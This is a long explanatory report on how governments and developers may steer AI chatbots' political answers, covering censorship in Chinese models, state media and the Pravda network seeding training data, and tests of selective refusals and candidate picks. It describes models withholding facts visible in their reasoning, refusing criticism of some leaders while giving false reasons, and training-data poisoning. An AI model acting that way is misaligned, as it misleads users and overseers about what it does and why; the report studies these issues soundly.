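A user who gets an evasive answer can't tell whether the model wrote it or a filter substituted it for a franker one. Some censorship clearly happens outside the model. In manual tests, Pan and Xu saw Ernie Bot suggest a change of subject and then erase the conversation. They ran their main experiment through the models' APIs, so it may have missed some of what ordinary users encounter. Qwen-Max, a commercial version of Qwen that Alibaba runs itself, returned so many errors that SpeechMap suspected an additional filter, according to *Measurements of censorship and code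 security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), by the anoni.net community.

If a developer has published a model's weights, testers can avoid the company's filters by running the model on their own computers, but the censorship often remains. R1dacted, a study that CEIAS cites, found it in DeepSeek-R1 when the model was run locally. More recently, Interpretic AI put Pan and Xu's questions to the downloadable Qwen3.8-27B in Chinese, and an AI grader judged 98 of 113 answers to sensitive questions to be censored. Interpretic publishes a modified version of Qwen that it says is almost free of censorship, so it has an interest in making the original look bad. It doesn't identify the grader, and anoni.net found no independent replication.

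Censorship in the weights could mean that the model never learned the facts or that later training taught it to withhold them. For DeepSeek, CEIAS cites evidence of withholding from Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, who compared the model's written reasoning with its final answers. Sensitive facts appeared in the reasoning, but the answers omitted or reworded them. DeepSeek's greater openness in English also suggests withholding, but this is weaker evidence because the model may have learned from more candid text in English.

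Chinese law doesn't clearly require a company to build censorship into a model that foreigners download. The *Interim Measures* exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the mainland public, and anoni.net found no provision specifically about publishing weights. Developers who do so anyway probably find it cheaper to train one model for both markets, or don't want to publish a version that would embarrass the government. Either way, a user in Berlin can get answers that a company shaped to satisfy Chinese regulators, even when no filter or Chinese server is involved.

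Trained-in censorship can also depend on what the model is told about its users. Ozerov found that Chinese models were generally less favourable to the Chinese government when told they were working for a company in the United States. A foreign customer who tests a model in English, with instructions that mention an American office, may therefore get a better impression of it than its Chinese-speaking users will.

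Nobody else can alter model weights that an auditor has already downloaded, which is an advantage over a hosted chatbot. For example, anyone can still run the January and May 2025 versions of R1 and compare them.

### Measuring steering without a promise

In these tests, researchers compared Chinese models with American ones, new versions with old ones, answers in Chinese with answers in English, and questions about China with similar questions about France. None of the tests relied on a promise of neutrality, which weakens the claim that outsiders need a developer's promise as a baseline. Researchers could also tell from the Interim Measures which way the answers would move, which gave them some of the help a promise would have provided.

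China was an unusually easy case to audit, however. The government had censored the same subjects for decades, so Pan and Xu could choose questions from its own blocked pages. The effects were also large, and an auditor doesn't need thousands of paired prompts when one model refuses 60% of requests and another refuses almost none. Pan and Xu could also compare Chinese models with those from developers outside Beijing's control. If a government could steer every widely used model, auditors would have only old versions and comparisons between countries, and the old versions would help only if they were more neutral.

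Rival models are an imperfect standard even when they are independent. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that American models may have absorbed Chinese state media, which would make a Chinese model look less slanted by comparison. A Chinese developer could also reply that the American answers are the biased ones. That defence works better for a question about a disputed border than for Kimi's answer about Australia, because no political viewpoint makes the Chinese Communist Party's leadership a good answer to a question about another country's foreign policy.

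Detecting the steering has done little to stop it. The China Media Project was already testing R1's answers in February 2025, and the version that DeepSeek released in May was much more evasive in Chinese. Foreign customers don't seem to penalize the steering much either. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) reports more than 3 billion downloads of Qwen and lists Airbnb and Uber among its users. A company that wants help with customer service may not care what the model says about Tiananmen, but a developer that disobeys the CAC can lose its business in China. A promise of neutrality wouldn't change these incentives.

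A promise could still help outsiders detect smaller slants on questions where independent models already disagree. Suppose Qwen described a Chinese tariff slightly more favourably than Gemini did. The difference wouldn't show which model was slanted, and each developer could defend its answer. If Alibaba had promised to treat both countries alike, a tester could compare Qwen's answers about matching Chinese and American tariffs and hold the company to that promise.

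## State media in the training data of models worldwide

The Chinese government has legal power over Alibaba and DeepSeek but not over OpenAI or Anthropic. It can still affect what ChatGPT and Claude tell people, because developers everywhere pretrain their models on web text, and a government that controls its country's media influences much of the web text in that country's language. This can happen without the developer cooperating or even noticing. It isn't steering in the strict sense, because the government doesn't control the AI system and the developer hasn't deliberately shifted its answers. But users may still get the government's position from a company they have no reason to connect with it.

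### From government scripts to training data

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces this influence in six studies, five of them about China. The researchers started with 530,694 newspaper articles that the central government had scripted and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then looked for matching text in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus made from Common Crawl, a web archive that many developers use. Software scored each web page by how many five-word sequences it shared with a state article. A page counted as a match if its score reached the level at which human readers generally suspected copying.

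About 3.1 million pages, or 1.64% of the Chinese documents, matched. The rate was similar for pages about football or the weather, but it ranged from 3% to 24% for pages that mentioned political leaders and institutions. A model learns about Chinese politics from those pages, so the overall figure understates the problem. Only 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, so a developer that blocked those sites would miss most of the copied text.

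The researchers also report that matching pages were 41 times as common as pages from Chinese Wikipedia. That comparison is uneven because it includes copies of state media from anywhere on the web but only Wikipedia's own pages. When they searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio fell to 12. Not every match is propaganda, since some pages share only the stock phrases of Chinese officials.

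OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested the companies' models indirectly. They picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were distinctive of state media, and gave each model the first ten words. GPT and Claude models completed 3% to almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. So the models had probably seen these phrases in training, but the test doesn't show how much state media they had seen or whether it affected their answers.

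### Adding state media to Llama 2

Because the researchers couldn't retrain ChatGPT without state media, they added Chinese text to Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta that had been trained on very little Chinese. They gave one copy further pretraining on scripted news, another on unscripted news from the state-controlled press about similar topics in the same years, and a third on other Chinese web pages. Each copy then received the same post-training in English. The researchers used GPT-4o to compare the copies' answers to 144 questions about Chinese politics with those of a Llama 2 without the added Chinese text.

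After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more pro-government answer nearly 80% of the time when the researchers asked in Chinese. A rate of 50% would mean the articles had no effect. The other two kinds of text also moved the answers towards the government, but less. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages answered yes, while the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country. The effect carried over to Japanese and, more weakly, to Korean, which share some written characters with Chinese, and there was some effect in English.

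The experiment probably exaggerates what happens in a commercial model. Llama 2 was trained on the state media last, and models tend to be influenced most by their most recent training data. Its earlier training data also contained little Chinese text, so it had few other accounts of Chinese politics to draw on. The 80% figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much.

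### The same question in two languages

If state media had affected commercial models in the same way, the models' answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages, then translated the answers so that nine research assistants couldn't tell the original language. The assistants judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. On questions about other subjects, they preferred it 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance, so GPT-3.5 wasn't simply more positive in Chinese.

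Larger models didn't do better. An AI judge rated the answer in Chinese as more favourable 72.6% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. The pattern was the same for questions that real users had asked about Xi or the Communist Party.

The last study covered 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, such as Vietnam, Turkmenistan and Denmark. The less free a country's press was, the more favourable to its government the models' answers were in the local language compared with English. In countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the local language were slightly more critical. OpenAI and Anthropic had retired most of the models studied by the time the paper appeared. According to *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article by the same researchers in Good Authority, the findings held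 when they repeated the work on newer models, including GPT-5.5.

The researchers tested two steps of this argument by experiment. They trained Llama 2 on text they chose, so they can say that the scripted articles changed its answers. They also chose the language of each question, so they can say that the language changed the answers of GPT and Claude. But they couldn't change the training data of GPT and Claude, so they can only infer that state media caused the gap between languages. The comparison of 37 countries shows only a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways. It also can't separate the effect of propaganda from that of censorship, which removes criticism from the web.

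State control of the media is the most likely explanation for this pattern. If models were instead inferring from the language that the user lives in the country and adapting their answers to suit them, much as the models in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiments adapted to a stated political identity, answers in Danish should also favor the Danish government. Countries with a free press showed no such pattern. The size of the effect of state media on commercial models is unknown, but it is probably smaller than the effect of controlling the developer. Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o and found that DeepSeek gave the more pro-China answer to 99% of the questions.

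### The Pravda network

Waight and colleagues have no evidence that governments meant to influence AI with this text, most of which was aimed at their own citizens. The pro-Russian Pravda network, however, may have been built to influence AI. It consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Few people read the sites, and The Decoder reports that one had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, suspected that they were really aimed at AI systems and called the tactic "LLM grooming". The project's researchers wrote more cautiously of a "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

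The first count of the network's effect came from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. In March 2025, its researchers Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024. They tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network, and the chatbots repeated the false claims 33% of the time.

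A second test, in April 2025, found much less. In *LLMs grooming or data voids*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Britain and Switzerland, repeating them to collect 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and Gemini gave two thirds of those. About 8% of answers cited a Pravda site, mostly while warning that the claim was unverified or false. Of the answers that cited a Pravda site without endorsing the claim, about a third treated the site as one side of "conflicting reports".

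Alyukov and colleagues attribute part of the difference to NewsGuard's method. They say NewsGuard used obscure questions designed to get past safety filters and counted some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation. NewsGuard didn't publish all its questions or its scoring rules, so outsiders can't check how much this mattered. The two tests also covered different chatbots. In a later, informal test described by the Australian university UTS (2025), ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of NewsGuard's false stories and linked to fact-checkers.

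Results within the second test also varied greatly with the kind of question. The three questions about widely debunked claims produced no citations of Pravda sites in 96 answers. NewsGuard's five questions produced 14 citations in 160 answers, and five very specific questions based on Pravda stories produced 20 in 160. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the citations resulted from "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published so little that a chatbot searching the web finds only bad ones. They argue that successful grooming would have produced citations on all kinds of subjects.

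A shortage of reliable sources on a subject doesn't rule out deliberate manipulation, because a competent propagandist would choose obscure subjects where there is little competition. Lawfare describes some falsehoods spreading into search results by accident and others being planted there for AI systems to find. Alyukov and colleagues reach a sounder practical conclusion, that most people will rarely see this material because they don't ask such narrow questions. However, their study used only English, and the risk may be greater in languages with less reliable text online.

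These tests mainly measured what chatbots found through web search, and a developer can quickly fix problems there by blocking a site. The effects of text used in pretraining are much harder to remove without damaging the model. The Pravda studies provide little evidence about whether the network has affected pretraining.

### What a promise of neutrality can do

Even if Anthropic tries in good faith to keep its promise of even-handedness, and no executive ever interferes with a political answer, Claude could still describe Vietnam's government more favorably in Vietnamese than in English. That would unintentionally break a promise that the model will treat both sides equally, but not a promise about the company's own conduct, such as OpenAI's promise not to use system messages to compromise objectivity.

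A developer's neutrality commitment can't deter a government whose state media slants a model's answers, because the government gains from the slant while the developer bears any loss of trust. The commitment can only give the developer a reason to look for the slant and outsiders a reason to demand a fix. The usual tests won't reveal the slant because they mostly cover American politics in English. A model could pass them and still repeat a government's line to most of that country's citizens.

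Comparing a model's answers across languages can expose slant from state media. A tester asks the same question in English and in the state media's language, translates the answers, and has judges who aren't told which language each answer came from say which is more favourable to the government. Questions about other countries serve as a control. As with swapping the sides of a dispute, nobody has to decide which answer is correct. But the comparison doesn't show which answer is fairer, since English-language sources have their own biases, and it misses any slant that has spread to both languages.

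A gap between languages doesn't show who caused it. Kimi K2 also repeats more party talking points in Chinese, but its developer has to obey Chinese rules, so the gap could come from those rules or from the training data. Testing models from unrelated companies helps narrow down the cause. If ChatGPT and Claude both favour a government when answering in that government's language, their shared sources are a likelier cause than an order to one company. If only one does, there is more reason to suspect its developer.

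Testers can't assume that a model's origin predicts its answers. *Friend or Foe* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) tested four open-weight models in Ukrainian, Russian and English on ten disputed wartime narratives, such as Russia's claim that Russians and Ukrainians are one people. All four were based on Google's Gemma 3, and developers had adapted some for Ukrainian or Russian users. When asked in Russian, the model adapted for Ukrainian users resisted Russian disinformation least, and the one adapted for Russian users rejected it most strongly. The study covered few narratives and one family of models, but a Ukrainian agency that tested its chatbot only in Ukrainian could have missed this weakness.

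### Remedies and the power they give developers

Waight and colleagues want developers to disclose more about their training data. The European Union's AI Act already includes transparency requirements for this data. But a list of websites would be of limited use, because most copied state text sits on sites that aren't known government or news outlets. Researchers would need to search the text itself or have the developer search it for them. A developer can therefore limit what outsiders find by choosing how much detail to release.

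*TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde filtered Russian propaganda out of the training data of a model for 34 European languages. Tilde first blocked websites that spread disinformation, including ones banned under EU law. It still found propaganda in the remaining Russian text, so it used software to sort that text into 200 groups by topic and deleted groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

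Tilde's reason was that Russian law punishes public opposition to the war with up to 15 years in prison, so Russian web text about the war is one-sided. That is a good reason to distrust the text, but deleting whole topics is crude. The filter could remove an exiled Russian journalist's report on the war along with the propaganda, leaving the model with less information in Russian on the subjects where accuracy matters most. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may reduce the model's understanding of Russian society. They hadn't tested the model for political bias, so nobody knows whether the filter worked. A developer in Moscow could use the same method, with a similar justification, to delete Ukrainian accounts of the war.

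A less drastic remedy is to down-weight coordinated text, so that an article copied to a thousand websites appears only a few times in training. The developer could find the copies with the matching method that Waight and colleagues used, but it would have to decide which copying counts as coordinated, since hundreds of papers also print the same news agency stories word for word and health ministries repeat the same advice about vaccines. If the developer exempts the sources it trusts, it is again choosing whose views the model learns. A fairer rule would apply the same threshold to every government, party and company. The developer would publish the threshold and any exceptions, so that outsiders could check whether it treated American and Chinese press releases alike.

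Developers could also add independent journalism instead of removing state media. State outlets often publish for free, while many independent newspapers charge readers or object to AI companies using their work without payment. Paying for more of that work would make the training data more balanced, but the developer would choose which newspapers to pay.

A developer could use post-training to make answers agree across languages, or translate every question into English before the model answers it. Waight and colleagues warn that this would remove only a visible symptom. The developer would have to choose which language's answer to copy, and if it always chose English, Vietnamese users would get the English-speaking world's view of their politics. Comparing answers across languages would also stop working as a test, because the answers would match whether or not they were fair.

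## Selective refusals and neutral apps: steering that a neutral tone can hide

State media can make a chatbot's answers about a government more favourable. A chatbot can also help a government by politely declining to criticise it, and a user who sees one such refusal may mistake it for neutrality. Two groups of researchers tested this kind of restraint in 2026. One asked models for protest flyers about leaders around the world and counted the refusals. The other asked two models to choose candidates in American elections, which the same companies' chatbot apps declined to do.

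### Who gets a protest flyer

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from six companies on ten countries and territories. Five places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States) have no such laws or hardly enforce them. The researchers chose four targets in each place: a high office, a named person, a governing institution and the government as a whole.

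Two of the seven requests were for critical material, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Three were for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether the user should support the government, and two concerned violence against the target. The researchers sent each request five times in March 2026, in English and from Australia, through the models' APIs with the cloud providers' extra filters switched off. Software sorted 13,524 answers into refusals and compliance, counting a flyer that only praised its target as a refusal. It agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a separate sample.

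The models refused 14% of requests for critical material about the permissive places and 34% about the restrictive ones. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive group. The estimate is rough because it rests on only ten places, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2.8 to 27. The models weren't more cautious about everything in the restrictive places, since they refused 41% of requests for opinions in each group and more than 90% of requests about violence in each.

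The average conceals large differences between models:

| Model | Refused critical material about permissive places | Refused it about restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

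Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the Board calls Claude Sonnet 4, had done well on Anthropic's even-handedness test, but that test covers only American politics, so it can't detect unequal treatment of foreign leaders. It would also be odd for Google to deliberately shield these governments from criticism in Gemini 3 Pro but not in Gemini 3 Flash.

### Rules that the models claimed to follow

Many refusals included a reason that the same model's other answers contradicted. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to write a flyer against Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdogan, it wrote that it couldn't target specific world leaders and added, "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country." Yet it wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, while refusing all five against Xi Jinping, the king of Thailand and the Saudi crown prince.

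Gemini 3 Pro wrote every flyer against Trump but refused three of the five against Xi. In one refusal, it described itself as "a helpful and neutral AI assistant" that doesn't produce content attacking world leaders. Its refusals about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia usually mentioned lèse-majesté, the crime of insulting a monarch. Llama 4 Maverick refused every flyer against Xi and the two kings, often with no explanation beyond "I can't help with that."

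The Board warns that a model's stated reasons for refusing do not reliably explain why it refused. Those reasons can still mislead users. Someone who asked only about Xi would wrongly conclude that the chatbot criticises no leaders, and would have no reason to ask about Trump.

Concern for the user's safety is a better reason, and it may explain some of the gap. The flyer request began by saying that there was a protest in the country concerned, so a model could reasonably treat a request about Thailand as coming from someone there, who might be imprisoned for the flyer. The requests came from Australia, so the Board argues that the refusals extend repressive laws to people in free countries, such as demonstrators in Brisbane. But they never mentioned Australia, and a model normally receives only the text of a request. Asking for a flyer to hand out in Brisbane would have tested the claim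 more directly.

But safety can't explain the whole pattern. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer against Erdogan, even though Turkey punishes such criticism. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests for critical material about Taiwan, which protects free speech, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. Perhaps it had learned to treat anything involving Taiwan as sensitive, much as Qwen did when asked about Taiwanese food.

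The models' yes-or-no answers were also inconsistent with each other. Models were more likely to say that the user should support a government if it was permissive, but also more likely to say that there was no good reason to protest against it if it was restrictive. They mentioned risk in 133 of the 232 answers that advised against protest in restrictive countries, compared with 18 of 145 such answers about other countries. Llama 4 Maverick never endorsed a restrictive government, yet it said there were no good reasons to protest against Xi or Erdogan. An auditor who averaged the two kinds of answer could find no slant.

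The Board can't say whether the unequal refusals came from training data, post-training, deliberate restrictions or a mixture. Its results are good evidence that several models treat the same request differently depending on whom it criticises, but they don't show that any government asked for this or that any company intended it. Meta funds the Board through an independent trust but had no role in the study, and its own model was among those with a large gap.

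### Nearly 500 races and one candidate each

Shortly before the American midterm elections of November 3, 2026, Convovo, a design and research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, published a more direct test. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that the researchers asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, through their APIs, whom to vote for in nearly 500 races for Congress and state governor. They told the models to name one candidate and not to "hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding."

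In *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*, Сизов (2026) reports that Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT chose the Democrat in 97%. They picked the same candidate in fewer than 10% of the races. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 strongly Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 strongly Democratic ones, so neither was simply predicting the winner.

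These percentages measure how consistently each model leaned, but not how strongly. A model with a faint preference for one party could pick that party's candidate every time if forced to choose. The prompt also gave no information about the voter, so the models had to rely on their own priorities or guess what the user wanted to hear. Törnberg and Schimmel found that models tend to assume an unidentified questioner wants the Democratic answer, which could explain some of GPT's choices.

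The two models also researched their answers differently. GPT more often searched for candidates' positions on health care and abortion, while Grok concentrated on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. Grok cited a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers, posts on X in 41% and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. It also used nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit, and OpenAI has content agreements with the last three. Grok was more likely than GPT to research both candidates, as GPT sometimes looked up only the Democrat.

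At the request of the news site TechCrunch, Parikh repeated 30 of the races without web search. GPT still chose 24 Democrats, picked one Republican and declined five times. Grok declined 27 times and chose Democrats in the other three races. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is in its weights, while Grok's depends on what it searches for and finds. The results support the conclusion about GPT well, but the one about Grok is less certain because a refusal doesn't show which candidate the model would have preferred.

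Hidden text in Grok's requests may also have influenced its answers. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92%, GPT chose Democrats* reports that the text was about 1,240 tokens long (roughly 900 words) and appeared in every request, whereas Begeek had written that it appeared in only some. That is long enough for detailed political instructions, but the researchers couldn't read it to check. Parikh thought Grok's written reasoning suggested that it had been told which positions were desirable.

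The Convovo test supports the claim that both models favour a party when a user demands a choice, but it doesn't show that either company arranged this. GPT's lean resembles that of many rival models, so shared training material is a likelier cause than an order. Stephanie Brandl says in University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) that all the most popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties when her team asked them for voting advice in Denmark.

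Grok's choices suited Elon Musk, who had given more than $445 million during the election cycle, mostly in support of Republicans. But neither a motive nor a test on one date can show that anyone steered the answers. Other measures of Grok have also produced different results. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a Washington Post investigation in which Grok leaned left more often than not.

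### What users of the ChatGPT app saw

OpenAI replied that the developer API "doesn't reflect the experience people have when they ask ChatGPT questions." This was a fair objection, because the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok both declined to name a candidate when the researchers asked the same question. The Model Spec also lets a user override OpenAI's objectivity rule, so a model that names a candidate when told to isn't necessarily breaking that rule.

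The result still matters despite this reply. Other companies build products on the API, and those products may lack the app's restraint. Parikh later used simple prompts to get the apps to recommend candidates, and their choices largely matched the earlier ones. An app can also decline to endorse anyone and still slant its account of the candidates.

Researchers at Princeton tested ChatGPT in people's own accounts, so OpenAI's objection to API tests does not apply. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) describes two rounds of questions, with 160 users before the midterms and 167 about a week after, all in five states with close Senate races. The participants' browsers sent each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of the user switched on and twice with it off. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, scored the answers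 from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans).

Before the election, participants asked ChatGPT whom they should vote for if they cared most about an issue such as the cost of living, and it named a candidate in 2 of 576 answers. Afterwards they asked whom they should have voted for, and it named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, usually a Democrat. It did so equally often with memory on and off, so it wasn't tailoring these recommendations to the user. Before the election, 78% of its answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, a nonprofit that supplies official voting information, and none did afterwards.

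The Princeton team can't tell whether the end of the election or the past tense of the questions made the difference. Either way, the restraint seems to have depended on a narrow rule about upcoming votes. While it held, ChatGPT still showed a lean on other subjects. Its answers to a repeated set of news questions averaged about −0.9 both before and after the election. That score is weaker evidence than the named candidates, because the judges may be slanted and honest news can be bad for the party in power.

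Few people are exposed to such steering for now. A Pew survey cited by IBTimes UK found that 8% of American adults had used chatbots for election information. Of those users, 40% (about 3% of all adults) wanted help choosing how to vote, and 76% wanted to know the candidates' positions. If an app only refuses to endorse candidates, its answers about their positions can still be steered.

### Six quiet forms of steering

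An owner or government could deliberately use any of the patterns in these tests. The patterns are hard to notice because each answer can sound calm, polite and balanced.

| Form of steering | Example | Would swapping the sides catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Selective refusal | Writing a flyer against Trump but not one against Xi | Yes, if the tester tries that pair |
| Choice of sources | Relying on one movement's voter guide | Partly, because the tester can see the citations but not the pages left out |
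| Choice of which issues matter | Judging every candidate on crime and none on health care | Not if the request already names the issue |
| Unequal caveats | Adding warnings to only one of two essays | Yes, if the grader scores caveats separately |
| False balance on settled facts | Presenting a certified election result as disputed | No, and the chatbot may get a perfect score |
| Enlarging what counts as contested | Treating a documented massacre as a matter of opinion | No, unless the tester also compares how the developer classifies similar facts |

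Selective refusal is the easiest form of steering to demonstrate, because a reader can see at a glance that an AI wrote one flyer and refused to write another. Unequal caveats take more judgment, because a warning about prison is useful to someone planning a protest in Bangkok but out of place for someone in London. Testers should therefore use pairs of requests in which the real risks are similar. Phan and colleagues' measures of covert bias also count selective caveats.

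A tester can learn more about a chatbot's choice of sources by asking the same questions with web search on and off, as Parikh did. If the slant disappears when search is off, the search or the pages it finds are probably responsible, but that doesn't show that the owner caused the slant. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study in which chatbots wouldn't endorse anyone in Georgia's Senate race but repeatedly cited the Democrat Jon Ossoff's website, because its pages were detailed and clearly labelled. Missing information doesn't prove that the owner steered the answers either. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) tested six popular models and found that 16% of their answers to voters' questions were accurate but left out something important, such as a deadline.

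Steering through the choice of issues is harder to catch with ordinary paired questions. A chatbot can answer fairly when a tester asks for the case for and against each candidate's crime policy, yet still bring up crime whenever a user asks an open question. To detect this, the tester also has to ask open questions and count which subjects come up. The tester can also vary the voter's policy views to separate the chatbot's priorities from the voter's. Miyazaki and Hall did this for a Japanese election with eleven parties. They gave five models invented voter profiles with different policy views and recorded which party each model recommended, collecting 36,300 observations.

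Even a perfect audit of this kind would not settle how an AI should turn a voter's values into advice. Hall, quoted by Stanford FSI, says that someone must decide this first. A voter who cares about both abortion and taxes may agree with a different party on each, so whoever sets the weight of each issue can decide which party the AI recommends.

The last two forms in the table are the most troubling for supporters of neutrality, because an owner could use them while claiming to be neutral. Testers can expose false balance by checking answers against an answer key. If a chatbot declines to discuss an election result because the result is supposedly contested, testers can check whether it used to discuss that result and whether it still discusses elections whose results suit its owner.

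### Neutrality as cover and as evidence

Neutrality could serve as cover for steering if it makes users trust an app's answers more. Gemini 3 Pro presented its refusal to criticise Xi as neutrality. ChatGPT declined to tell people how to vote, and a user who noticed this might reasonably trust its summary of the candidates more. The earlier experiment on perceived bias suggests that such trust would make steering more effective. However, none of the 2026 tests measured whether a neutral tone made users more trusting, so the added trust is still an inference.

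Supporters of neutrality can answer that the claim also exposed the inequality. Nobody has to decide how much criticism Xi deserves to see that a model broke its stated rule. Ten requests, five about Xi and five about Trump, are enough to show it, and anyone can repeat them. A company that had promised to treat such requests alike couldn't reply that its model is free to be more careful about some countries.

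A model's claim about itself isn't a promise by its developer, and the companies with the largest gaps had made narrower promises. Anthropic's standards and Google's guidelines cover the companies' own apps, while the Board used the API with its own system prompt. Meta's claim of nearly equal refusals didn't concern criticism of foreign leaders. OpenAI's rule against unjustified political refusals comes closest to covering what the Board tested, and GPT-5.2 refused the two groups about equally. This is consistent with the idea that an exact promise improves behaviour, but one model isn't enough evidence to establish it.

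In the ballot test, the promise worked more as a defence. OpenAI could point to an app that declined to choose, even though the model it sells to developers chose Democrats almost every time. A promise best shields a company from criticism when it restricts a conspicuous act, such as an endorsement, in one product and does not restrict sources, emphasis or refusals.

A more useful commitment would cover the API's default behaviour as well as the app, and would have the model grant or refuse the same request whichever party, leader or government it concerns. It would need published exceptions, for instance where a flyer could put the user in prison. The Board also wants companies to disclose government requests that affect a model's answers, and to tell users when a law, a policy or official pressure has led to a refusal. If a company adopted that disclosure rule and its model falsely cited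 a policy against criticising any leader, the false statement would be the company's own, and a tester could disprove it by asking for a flyer about another leader.

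## American federal rules that require neutral AI

The United States government has made neutrality a condition of selling AI to federal agencies. This condition has more force than a pledge on a website, because an agency can refuse to buy the product, or stop using it, if it decides the company hasn't complied. But the government also has an interest in what chatbots answer, because people often ask them about it.

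### The order and its two principles

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which tells agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

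That exception makes the order less strict than it sounds, and this part of the text mainly prohibits hidden steering. A chatbot may write a partisan speech for a user who asks for one. A vendor can also comply by being open about its ideological judgments, for example by disclosing the system prompt. Read literally, the order would let a company sell an agency a chatbot with socialist instructions, as long as users could easily find them. The ban also covers only intentional judgments, so the unplanned leftward lean that researchers have found in many models wouldn't breach it.

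The order is much less even-handed about which ideas count as ideological. It calls DEI one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies, and counts critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism as part of it. It names no idea associated with the right. People disagree about how far systemic racism explains the income gap between Black and white Americans, so a neutral AI would set out the evidence on each side. But the order gives vendors a reason to train their models to dismiss the concept.

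The order's examples of bias are more persuasive than its list of ideas. One model changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in pictures. Another refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but did so for other races. A third answered that nobody should misgender a person even to stop a nuclear apocalypse, which OpenAI's rules now treat as wrong. A tester could catch the first error with an answer key and the second by swapping the groups in the request, without having any opinion on DEI.

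### What vendors must disclose

Vought (2025), the director of the White House budget office, explained how to apply the order in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a memorandum of December 11, 2025, known as M-26-04. He repeated both principles but left out the words "such as DEI". Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give employees a way to report answers that violate the principles. New contracts for language models must require compliance, and agencies should add the requirement to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them. The memorandum expires after two years unless the budget director decides otherwise, while the order has no expiry date.

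Agencies must ask every vendor for its acceptable use policy, the developer's summary documents about the model, guidance for users, and a channel for complaints about biased answers. An agency can also request the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, and the results of bias tests such as paired prompts. It can ask about training done abroad and changes made to comply with the rules of any government other than the U.S. federal government. It should avoid demanding the model's weights.

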